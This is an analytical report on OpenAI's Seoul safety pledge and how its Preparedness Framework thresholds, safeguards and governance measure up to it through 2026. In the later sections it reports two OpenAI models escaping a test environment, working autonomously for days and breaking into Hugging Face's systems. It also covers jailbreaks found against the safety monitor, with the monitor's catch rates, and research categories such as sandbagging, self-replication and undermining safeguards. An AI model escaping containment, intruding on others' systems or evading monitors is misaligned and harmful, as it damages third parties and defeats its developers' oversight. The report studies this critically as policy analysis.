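# OpenAI's Seoul pledge to set and disclose thresholds for severe AI risk

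## What OpenAI promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are a voluntary pledge about severe risks from the most advanced AI. OpenAI and fifteen other companies made it on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. The United Kingdom and South Korea hosted the two-day summit as a follow-up to the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain had held at Bletchley Park six months earlier. The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists the others: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

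Each company promised to show how it was keeping the commitments by publishing a safety framework, a written policy for measuring and containing severe risks. The deadline was the next summit, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) dates to 10 and 11 February 2025, in Paris. A company that already had such a policy did not need to write a new one, and OpenAI had adopted its Preparedness Framework in December 2023.

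No regulator enforces the pledge, and a company that breaks it faces no penalty. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher and Turing Prize winner, welcomed it in the press release but added that it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Some have since been introduced. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 increasingly require the kind of framework that companies promised in Seoul. The Californian law requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers their thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to the passage reproduced in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI covers its duties under both laws in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and keeps the Preparedness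 Framework as its own approach. Neither law makes the Seoul pledge itself legally binding.

### The eight paragraphs

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the full text, has a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs and a few closing definitions. Paragraphs I to V cover managing risk, VI accountability, and VII and VIII openness to outsiders.

Paragraph I requires companies to assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should cover what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it and how well the safeguards work.

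The main promise is in paragraph II, where the signatories commit to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". A company must check whether a model has breached a threshold and also monitor how close it is to a breach, so a yes-or-no check at release is not enough. It should take input on the thresholds from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", which for OpenAI means the United States. The thresholds should also fit the international agreements that this government has joined. The company should explain how it arrived at the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. The explanation and the examples are the easiest of these duties to overlook, and probably the easiest to check, because a reader can look for them in the published document.

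The signatories defined neither "severe" nor "intolerable". The law firm Freshfields reads the pledge as letting each company decide which risks are intolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) argues that without a common definition or scale, anyone setting thresholds starts from an incomplete premise. Its own definition extends beyond weapons and hacking to inequality and unwelcome changes in social norms. A company could comply with paragraph II using either that definition or one that counts only mass-casualty events.

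The next day, 27 nations and the EU offered a little more guidance. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they gave examples of AI abilities that could pose severe risks, such as meaningfully helping non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight through deception or self-replication. They also set out to develop shared thresholds. The companies had already signed their own text, which does not include those examples.

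Under Paragraph III, companies must explain how they will choose and apply safeguards, which the pledge calls "mitigations." Its two examples are changing how the system behaves and securing the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's protections.

Under Paragraph IV, companies set out "explicit processes they intend to follow" if a model's risks meet or exceed a threshold. Those processes must let development and deployment continue only if the company assesses that residual risk, the risk left once safeguards are in place, would stay below the threshold. In the commitment that drew the headlines, the company will not "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if, "in the extreme", no safeguards can keep the risks below the thresholds.

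The
words "in the extreme" weaken the commitment less than it might seem. Even if a company argues that a fix is coming and that it has therefore not reached the extreme, the ordinary rule still bars it from proceeding until it judges the residual risk low enough. The paragraph is weaker elsewhere, because the company makes the assessment itself, with no outsider to confirm it, and directly promises only to describe a process that it *intends* to follow. Paragraph VI tightens this somewhat by committing the signatories to adhere to paragraphs I to V and to assign the roles, responsibilities and resources for doing so. Paragraph V adds a duty to keep investing in all of this, including in checks on whether the safeguards still suffice.

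Paragraph IV of the pledge covers developing models as well as releasing them. This matters because an unreleased model can still be stolen, or cause harm when its developer uses it. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, summed up the pledge more narrowly, as thresholds beyond which companies "won't release their models", and many people would remember it that way.

In paragraph VII the companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the other commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the ...". Each company again decides for itself whether an exception applies. It should still share the withheld details with trusted actors such as its home government, though once more only "as appropriate". Under paragraph VIII, companies explain "how, if at all" they involve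 governments, academics, civil society and the public in judging their risks, their framework and their adherence to it, so a company that involves nobody can comply by saying so.

The pledge's widest loophole is in the preamble. Because the science is young, the companies' approaches to all eight paragraphs "may evolve in the future", provided that they make the changes public and give their reasons. Thresholds are part of the approach, so a company whose model is nearing a threshold could raise it, publish an explanation, and stay within the letter of the pledge. There is a fair case for allowing changes, because nobody in 2024 knew how to measure these risks well and a company that locked itself into a bad threshold would help no one.

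### Capability thresholds and limits on residual risk

The closing definitions limit the pledge to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. They also say companies can base thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the deployment setting or other factors, but it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

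A capability threshold describes something a model can do, and a developer must respond if it finds that its model can do it. A risk threshold, which is common in other industries, limits how likely a harm of a given size may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites American aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

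Suppose a company trains a model, Alder, and finds that it can guide someone with basic laboratory training through making a known pathogen. The company has named this ability as its capability threshold, so Alder has crossed it. The company then trains Alder to refuse such requests, adds monitoring and bans suspicious accounts. Alder is still over the threshold because the ability is still in the weights, and anyone who steals them or gets past the refusals with prompts can use it.

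Suppose the same company also limits residual risk, so that releasing a model may add no more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. The company estimates that Alder without safeguards would add 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit. If the safeguards stop 95% of dangerous attempts and the risk falls in proportion, the added risk is 1 in 200,000 and the company may release Alder. A month later, testers find a trick that lets half of the attempts through. The added risk is now 1 in 20,000, five times the limit, so the company must withdraw Alder until it repairs the safeguards, even though the model's capabilities haven't changed.

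The second method relies on the 1 in 10,000 figure, which is close to a guess for Alder because engineers lack the long records of failures they have for aircraft. A company that wants to release also has a strong reason to guess low. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, likewise calls capability thresholds an effective compromise because developers can measure them more easily. It adds that they may miss how people will use a system after release.

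OpenAI based its thresholds on model capabilities, though its terminology at first made this unclear. Koessler and colleagues point out in a footnote that what OpenAI called "risk thresholds" in 2023 described what models could do, not the likelihood or severity of harm.

That choice doesn't fit all of the Seoul wording. The phrase "unless adequately mitigated" in paragraph II suits a capability threshold, which marks the point at which the risk would be intolerable if the company did nothing. But in paragraph IV, companies are to compare the risk that remains *after* safeguards with the same thresholds. That comparison doesn't quite make sense for Alder, since refusals and account bans don't remove the model's ability to coach a novice. The most sensible reading is probably that safeguards must reduce the risk to what a model just short of the threshold would pose without them. Someone still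 has to judge when they have done so, and a capability threshold alone doesn't provide a standard for that. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the same gap: mature safety-critical industries separate the risk before safeguards from the risk after them and check the remaining risk against preset criteria, whereas AI developers mostly use capability thresholds in place of such criteria.

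OpenAI's later document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, does separate the two. OpenAI first sorts models into tiers by capability, then decides whether the residual risk is acceptable based on the scale and probability of harm and whether the safeguards suffice. If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. The passage on acceptance does not specify a numerical limit for that risk.

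### OpenAI's account of the pledge in May 2024

On the day of the announcement, OpenAI (2024) published a post that presented the commitments as "aligning with steps we have already taken". It said they included a pledge to publish safety frameworks "like the Preparedness Framework", which OpenAI had adopted the year before. In the UK government's press release, Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, similarly called the commitments a step toward "broader implementation" of practices like that framework. She was "particularly glad" of the emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science, referring to the clause that lets companies change course.

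So OpenAI treated the pledge largely as a request that other companies do what it was already doing. This was fair as far as the deadline went, since its framework had been public for more than a year by the Paris summit. But the existing framework is weaker evidence that OpenAI met the pledge's requirements on content, because OpenAI wrote it five months before the Seoul text existed, without paragraph II's explanation and examples to work from.

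In the post, OpenAI also promised not to release a model that crossed the "Medium" risk threshold until safeguards had brought its "post-mitigation score back to 'Medium'". This is close to the sensible reading of paragraph IV, in which safeguards reduce the risk to that of a less capable model. As worded in the post, the rule covers only release; the framework covers development separately. OpenAI said its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and makes recommendations, company leadership makes the final decision, and the board of directors provides oversight.

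OpenAI has not since disowned any of these commitments. Just before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) called itself a signatory of the "Seoul Framework", said it would continue to fulfil its voluntary commitments, and announced it was revising the Preparedness Framework.

The wording of the pledge yields eight questions to put to OpenAI's documents and conduct:

1. Has OpenAI published thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explained how it chose them, and given specific examples (paragraph II)?
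2. Can someone assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and does OpenAI monitor how close its models are (paragraph II and the closing definitions)?
3. Did outsiders, including the US government where appropriate, have a say in where the thresholds lie (paragraph II)?
4. Has OpenAI explained how it will choose and apply safeguards, including security for unreleased weights (paragraph III)?
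5. When a model reaches a threshold, does OpenAI go ahead only after assessing that the residual risk is low enough, and by what standard (paragraph IV)?
6. Is there a rule for stopping if safeguards fall short, and does it cover development as well as deployment (paragraph IV)?
7. Do particular people at OpenAI have the responsibility and the resources to make the company follow its framework, and does it follow it (paragraph VI)?
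8. Does OpenAI publish what it does, the part that outsiders play, and its reasons whenever it changes its approach (the preamble and paragraphs VII and VIII)?

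## How the High and Critical levels answer the pledge

OpenAI published the beta of its Preparedness Framework before the Seoul pledge and version 2 almost eleven months after it. The two editions limit risk in different ways.

### The beta's two caps

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) sorted dangerous capabilities into four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and do AI research. OpenAI would rate each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in every category. OpenAI called the levels "speculative" and expected to refine them.

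OpenAI would give each model two scores in each category. For the pre-mitigation score, it would test the model at its most dangerous, without safeguards and with extra training for the misuse in question. For the post-mitigation score, it would run the same tests with the safeguards on. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was Medium or lower, and develop it further only if that score was High or lower. It could still work to make a model safer if that score was Critical.

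The two caps allowed OpenAI to keep building a model that it considered too dangerous to release. That is defensible as long as nobody steals the model, so the beta required hardened security by the time a model's pre-mitigation score reached High.

OpenAI was still using the beta when the Seoul deadline arrived. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the company published *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, in which it presented the beta as progress on the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul. OpenAI repeated both caps in the update but did not say which risks were intolerable or how it had chosen its thresholds. It promised a revised framework "later this year" and published it on 15 April, two months after the deadline.

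OpenAI did not break its pledge by delaying, since the beta already met the deadline, but because of the delay its thresholds on that day were still the ones it had set before signing.

### What version 2 counts as severe

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) never mentions Seoul or uses the word "intolerable", and neither does OpenAI's post announcing it, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Readers have to work out for themselves which passage answers which promise.

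Version 2 defines severe harm, which the pledge left open: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set this threshold high on purpose, so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. The threshold is far higher than the one in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties. That framework covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people and injured few others would exceed that threshold but could still fall short of severe harm in version 2.

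OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the scale defined above.
- Net new: nobody could have caused that harm at the same scale or cost, or with the same skills, using the tools of 2021.
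- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the damage at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it.

The three categories that passed are biology and chemistry, AI self-improvement, and cybersecurity. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. In AI self-improvement, High means the equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical means a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months.

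OpenAI also named five research categories, which it studies without setting High or Critical thresholds. They are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. Yet the governments' own examples of severe risks in Seoul included models that evade oversight through deception or self-replication. In the beta, a model that could survive and replicate in the wild, or steal its own weights, was Critical. In version 2, neither ability has its own level. OpenAI says it doesn't yet understand well enough how these harms would unfold. The abilities still count indirectly, because the safeguards on a model that is High or Critical in a tracked category must withstand any tendency of the model to undermine them.

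Version 2 also dropped the Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI says "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". That is an odd description of Medium, which had been the cap on every release, a rule OpenAI had restated two months earlier. It makes more sense if, as version 2 also says, even OpenAI's most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology and hacking. In that case, the company had never needed safeguards to bring a model back down to Medium in those areas.

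### Why persuasion and nuclear weapons dropped out

The beta treated persuasion as a potential catastrophe. A High model would be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and a Critical one could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Version 2 removed persuasion, even from the research categories. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion does not fit its criteria. It did not say which criterion persuasion fails, but it is probably the fifth, since propaganda usually works slowly and people can respond to it. OpenAI would instead rely on its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

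Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions for *Fortune* in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, objected that it ignored context, because persuasion can be far more dangerous to children or people in authoritarian states. An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the move, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and that its harm is more ambiguous than that of a chemical attack.

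Terms of service and customer monitoring work well against scams and ordinary propaganda, which a company can look for once people are using the model, but poorly against what the beta called Critical. A model that could talk almost anyone into anything could persuade OpenAI's own staff before release, when those measures offer no protection. OpenAI had considered this in 2023, when it included in the beta a sample test of whether a model could convince employees to copy its weights to a new location.

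OpenAI returned to the subject in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists "harmful manipulation" among the risks it covers. The company calls its approach to this risk exploratory, describes no levels for it, and still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

OpenAI had a different reason for moving nuclear and radiological threats to the research categories. Building a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge, fissile material and special equipment, and OpenAI says nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. The Seoul text gives this some support, since it says it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. But this leaves one of the most obvious routes to mass death without a threshold, partly because it is hard to test. OpenAI says it will work with US national security officials on how to assess the risk, and that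 it trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons.

Paragraph II doesn't list the risks a company must cover, and the preamble allows changes that a company publishes and explains. OpenAI published and explained its changes, so neither one violates the pledge's wording. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology described to Goldman and Kahn the worry that companies may downgrade particular risks just as their models start to approach them.

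### Cybersecurity in both versions

Cybersecurity is in both editions, so the change in the levels is easiest to see there. An exploit is a way to break into a system through a software flaw, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. Hardened targets are systems with strong defenses.

| | Beta | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps attackers only with non-programming work, such as translation | No such level |
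| Medium | Makes attackers much faster at key tasks, for example by more than halving the time needed | No such level |
| High | Develops high-value exploits against hardened targets unaided, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed plan | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
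| What High forbids | Release, until safeguards bring the score down to Medium | External release without strong safeguards against misuse; large-scale internal use without strong safeguards against the model's own misbehavior |
| Critical | Develops zero-day exploits of every severity in all software projects unaided, or devises and carries out novel attacks when given only a broad goal | Develops zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems unaided, or passes the beta's other test |
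| What Critical forbids | Further development, except for safety, until safeguards bring the score down to High | Further development, until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security standards suited to Critical |

The cybersecurity capability thresholds seem to have become stricter in version 2, although some critics treated that version as a general loosening. The Critical level used to require a model to break into *all* software projects, which perhaps no model could ever do, and now requires it to break into many well-defended systems. High also looks easier to reach, since "reasonably hardened" is a weaker requirement than "hardened".

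For biology, by contrast, version 2 raised the thresholds. In the beta, a model that enabled *anyone* to create a known threat was Critical, but in version 2 it is only High. The beta also rated a model High if it helped an expert develop any new kind of threat, because even a weak one is "a leading indicator for catastrophic new threats". In version 2, that ability crosses a threshold only if the new threat is highly dangerous.

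The strongest rule in version 2, shown in the last row of the table, requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model that is Critical in any tracked category until the company has specified suitable safeguards and security controls. Read literally, the rule lets OpenAI resume development once it has written those standards down. A separate rule closes most of that gap by requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

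Version 2 describes security controls and sample safeguards for High models but not for Critical ones. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 1 September 2026, it designated a model Critical for the first time, still using version 2's definition, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Two weeks earlier, it had said that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

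### Where the intolerable line lies

The beta defined intolerable risk more clearly. A post-mitigation score above Medium was intolerable in a released model, and a score above High was intolerable in one under development. This is close to the comparison that paragraph IV of the pledge calls for.

In version 2, OpenAI itself calls the beta's method of working out the score "flawed". Alder, for example, is the imaginary model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Under the beta, OpenAI would train Alder to refuse and then run the biology test again. If Alder refused the test questions, its score would fall to Medium and OpenAI could release it, even if the testers had missed a way around the refusals. Account bans and monitoring might be Alder's best protection, but they would barely affect the score because they don't change how the model answers a test.

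The replacement process produces better evidence. OpenAI's staff list the ways a release could lead to severe harm, match each to specific safeguards, and choose how to measure whether each safeguard works. They might hire people to try to get past the model's refusals, check how many attacks the monitors catch, or time how long OpenAI takes to block a new jailbreak. They put the results in a Safeguards Report, along with an assessment of the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

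Version 2 tells staff to set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but it publishes none of these thresholds and gives no figure for acceptable residual risk. If Alder's safeguards stopped 95% of dangerous attempts, a reader of version 2 could not tell whether OpenAI would release Alder. The advisory group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose, so the same safeguards might pass in one year and fail in another. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks", although the board of directors can reverse it.

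*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, calls version 2 "clearly better" than the beta because its structure is more sensible. But it objects that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards mostly don't specify a level of assurance. The objection is right about residual risk, but it is a little too harsh overall, since the framework does commit OpenAI to not releasing a High model without safeguards.

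OpenAI is not alone in this. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls the world's risk management frameworks "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks. An invented number might have been worse than none, but OpenAI could have published something short of a probability, such as the share of attacks that its monitors must catch. Its own procedure already requires staff to set figures of that kind.

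### Version 2 against paragraph II

Version 2 meets the central requirement in paragraph II for the three tracked categories. OpenAI would not release a model that reaches High without adequate safeguards, or continue developing one that reaches Critical without them. Version 2 does not use the word "intolerable", but its thresholds serve the purpose described in the pledge, except for High in self-improvement, where the only specific requirement is better security.

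OpenAI says less about how it arrived at the thresholds. The beta gave a rationale for every level in every category. Version 2 has the five criteria, which explain why OpenAI tracks a subject, and a short description of the harm each threshold could lead to. It doesn't explain why each threshold is set where it is, such as why Critical self-improvement begins at five times the 2024 pace rather than three.

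Specific examples of intolerable situations are even harder to find. Version 2 illustrates some of its thresholds, comparing a highly dangerous new threat to the most serious class of biological agents on the US government's list, but the illustrations only describe abilities. The beta had two worked scenarios. In one, a newly trained model scores High in persuasion. In the other, a better prompting technique leads OpenAI to forecast a Critical score in cybersecurity within six months. In both, the safeguards work, outside auditors confirm it, and OpenAI goes ahead. Version 2 dropped the scenarios, and neither edition describes a model that OpenAI would have to abandon.

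The pledge also calls for companies to monitor how close a model is to a threshold. The beta required new tests whenever effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled, and monthly reports to OpenAI's leadership and board. Version 2 sets no fixed interval, but it requires automated tests before each covered release. Scores chosen in advance signal that a model may have reached a threshold, and staff are to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross one. Version 2 also has no Medium level, so the public has less information for judging how far below High a model is.

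Breaches may also have become harder to detect. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because version 2 no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, which have extra training for a particular purpose. Version 2 still requires testing with a model that almost never refuses, but it mentions fine-tuning mainly for cases where OpenAI will release the weights. A criminal who stole unreleased weights could also fine-tune them. OpenAI partly allows for this by treating each test result as a lower bound on what a model can do.

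Version 2 lists the US government and its partners among those whose feedback OpenAI uses "where appropriate" in deciding which capabilities to track and where to set thresholds. It does not report what officials advised or whether their advice changed any threshold. According to the February 2025 update, the American and British AI safety institutes had evaluated what two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1, could do. But the update doesn't mention either institute advising on where the thresholds should be.

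## What OpenAI did when models reached the thresholds

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. In July, two of its models broke into another company's systems, and outside experts asked whether OpenAI had passed the Critical threshold without declaring it. OpenAI first designated a model Critical in September.

### How OpenAI decides

In version 2, OpenAI sets out the procedure for a release in seven steps:

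1. Staff run automated tests on any model with a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold.
2. They put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group.
3. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, using all the evidence and not only the scores. If it is unsure, it can ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders.
4. For a model over a threshold, staff write the Safeguards Report. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards too weak and proposes stronger ones or a narrower release.
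5. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information about the decision, and the board can reverse it.
7. OpenAI publishes its test results and its reasons for a major release, plus its safeguards if the model is above High. It may redact details to protect safety or intellectual property.

The advisory group has little power of its own. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair for limited terms and can make decisions without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

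The steps also focus on releases. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk before a model's release, OpenAI picks a checkpoint to assess while the model is still in training. This leaves much to OpenAI's discretion, even though the Seoul pledge covers development as well as deployment.

Version 2 also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in an area where it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

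This has some logic, because refusing a dangerous request prevents less harm if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But if the rival has no safeguards, almost anything would satisfy the third condition. The main limit is then the first condition, and OpenAI decides whether that one is met. The Seoul pledge has no such exception. Under Paragraph IV, a company compares a model's residual risk with its own threshold, whatever competitors do. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause in 2026.

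### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the first to reach the company's preset scores on all three of its hacking tests: competition puzzles, attacks on web applications, and whole operations against a simulated network. It completed 80% of the network scenarios, against 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI considers those scores necessary but not sufficient for High, so it could neither confirm nor rule out that the model was High. It applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

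To limit misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations automatically, banned abusive accounts and required identity checks from heavy users of the riskiest functions. On deliberately difficult examples, the monitor caught 78% of the dangerous prompts and 89% of the dangerous answers. Testers found six universal jailbreaks, prompts that reliably got past it, and the UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that such jailbreaks are hard to find, that people who use them still risk detection, and that it could fix them quickly. The Safety Advisory Group agreed that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. OpenAI published the monitor's detection rates, which version 2 does not promise to do, but did not disclose what rates it required.

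The public dispute was about a different set of safeguards, meant to protect against a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. Version 2 requires them when OpenAI uses a model with High cybersecurity capability internally on a large scale. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of going ahead without them, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) in *Fortune*.

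In a note in the system card, OpenAI called version 2's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy, based on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the advisory group.

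The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in version 2 in the column that describes the possible harm, but the column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, and the wording seems to support him. OpenAI's reading is more plausible as an account of what it intended, because a model that can't work alone for long is less able to sabotage anything.

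Even on that reading, the evidence was thin. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. When it couldn't rule out High hacking ability, it assumed the model had it, but it did not make the same assumption about autonomy. It also conceded that its internal monitoring, which reviewed the model's actions only afterwards, would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use. So if version 2 did require safeguards for internal use, OpenAI did not have adequate ones.

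The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, which OpenAI published before GPT-5.3-Codex, said the company was already planning as though each new model could reach High, so it had some warning.

OpenAI's policy was voluntary, but California's SB 53, which had taken effect in January, requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. It also forbids misleading statements about compliance, and penalties could run into millions of dollars. A company could therefore be fined for breaking its framework, but not for breaking the Seoul pledge itself. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the requirement a low floor, since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The state attorney general's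 office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding on GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have followed.

Since 28 May, however, OpenAI's framework under the Californian law has been the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Its top cybersecurity tier repeats version 2's definition of Critical almost word for word but omits the instruction to halt development. That instruction therefore probably had less legal force by the time OpenAI needed it.

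### The question of July 2026

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that several experts thought the models had reached the Critical threshold. Calvin said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met the definition. Johnston thought so too on a plain reading, but saw room for dispute because the definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and those in the incident might not have been severe enough.

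That doubt applies to only one of the two routes to Critical. The other requires a novel attack strategy against hardened targets, regardless of how severe the flaws are, and version 2 doesn't define "novel" or "hardened". The pledge calls for thresholds whose breach can be assessed, yet people who knew the framework well couldn't tell from the public evidence whether the Critical threshold had been crossed.

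OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the Critical rating but promised a technical report. On 7 August it partly answered them, writing that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. On 1 September it said Astra, which had played no part in the incident, was the first model it was designating Critical. This implies that the unreleased model from July had not received that rating, but OpenAI did not explain why in either post.

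The incident also reopened the February dispute. The models reportedly worked on their own for days, which looks like the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI could reply that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment", the term used in version 2. But it later acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training and test run in which models used tools.

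In a letter dated 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop such tests until it could show that it could control them. California's attorney general opened an investigation of the breach, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a report by Politico. The incident apparently fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which also draws on Politico.

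The *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that OpenAI denied this on 18 August. The company said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its report. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, so the dispute is mostly about whether a preparedness team still exists. Paragraph VI of the pledge requires assigned roles and enough resources. A divided structure can provide both, though it may make it harder for anyone to see a model's risks as a whole.

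### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI described its handling of Astra in a series of posts between 7 August and 3 September. Reinforcement learning, mentioned below, is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, including some for Astra | To secure its training systems after the incident |
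| 7 August | Said it could not rule out Critical, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls | Results of Astra's tests |
| 18 August | Said it would revise the Preparedness Framework, and kept its largest planned training run on hold | The incident and Astra's abilities |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| 1 September | Designated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | Further tests of the model and its safeguards |
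| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra | The safeguards described two days earlier |

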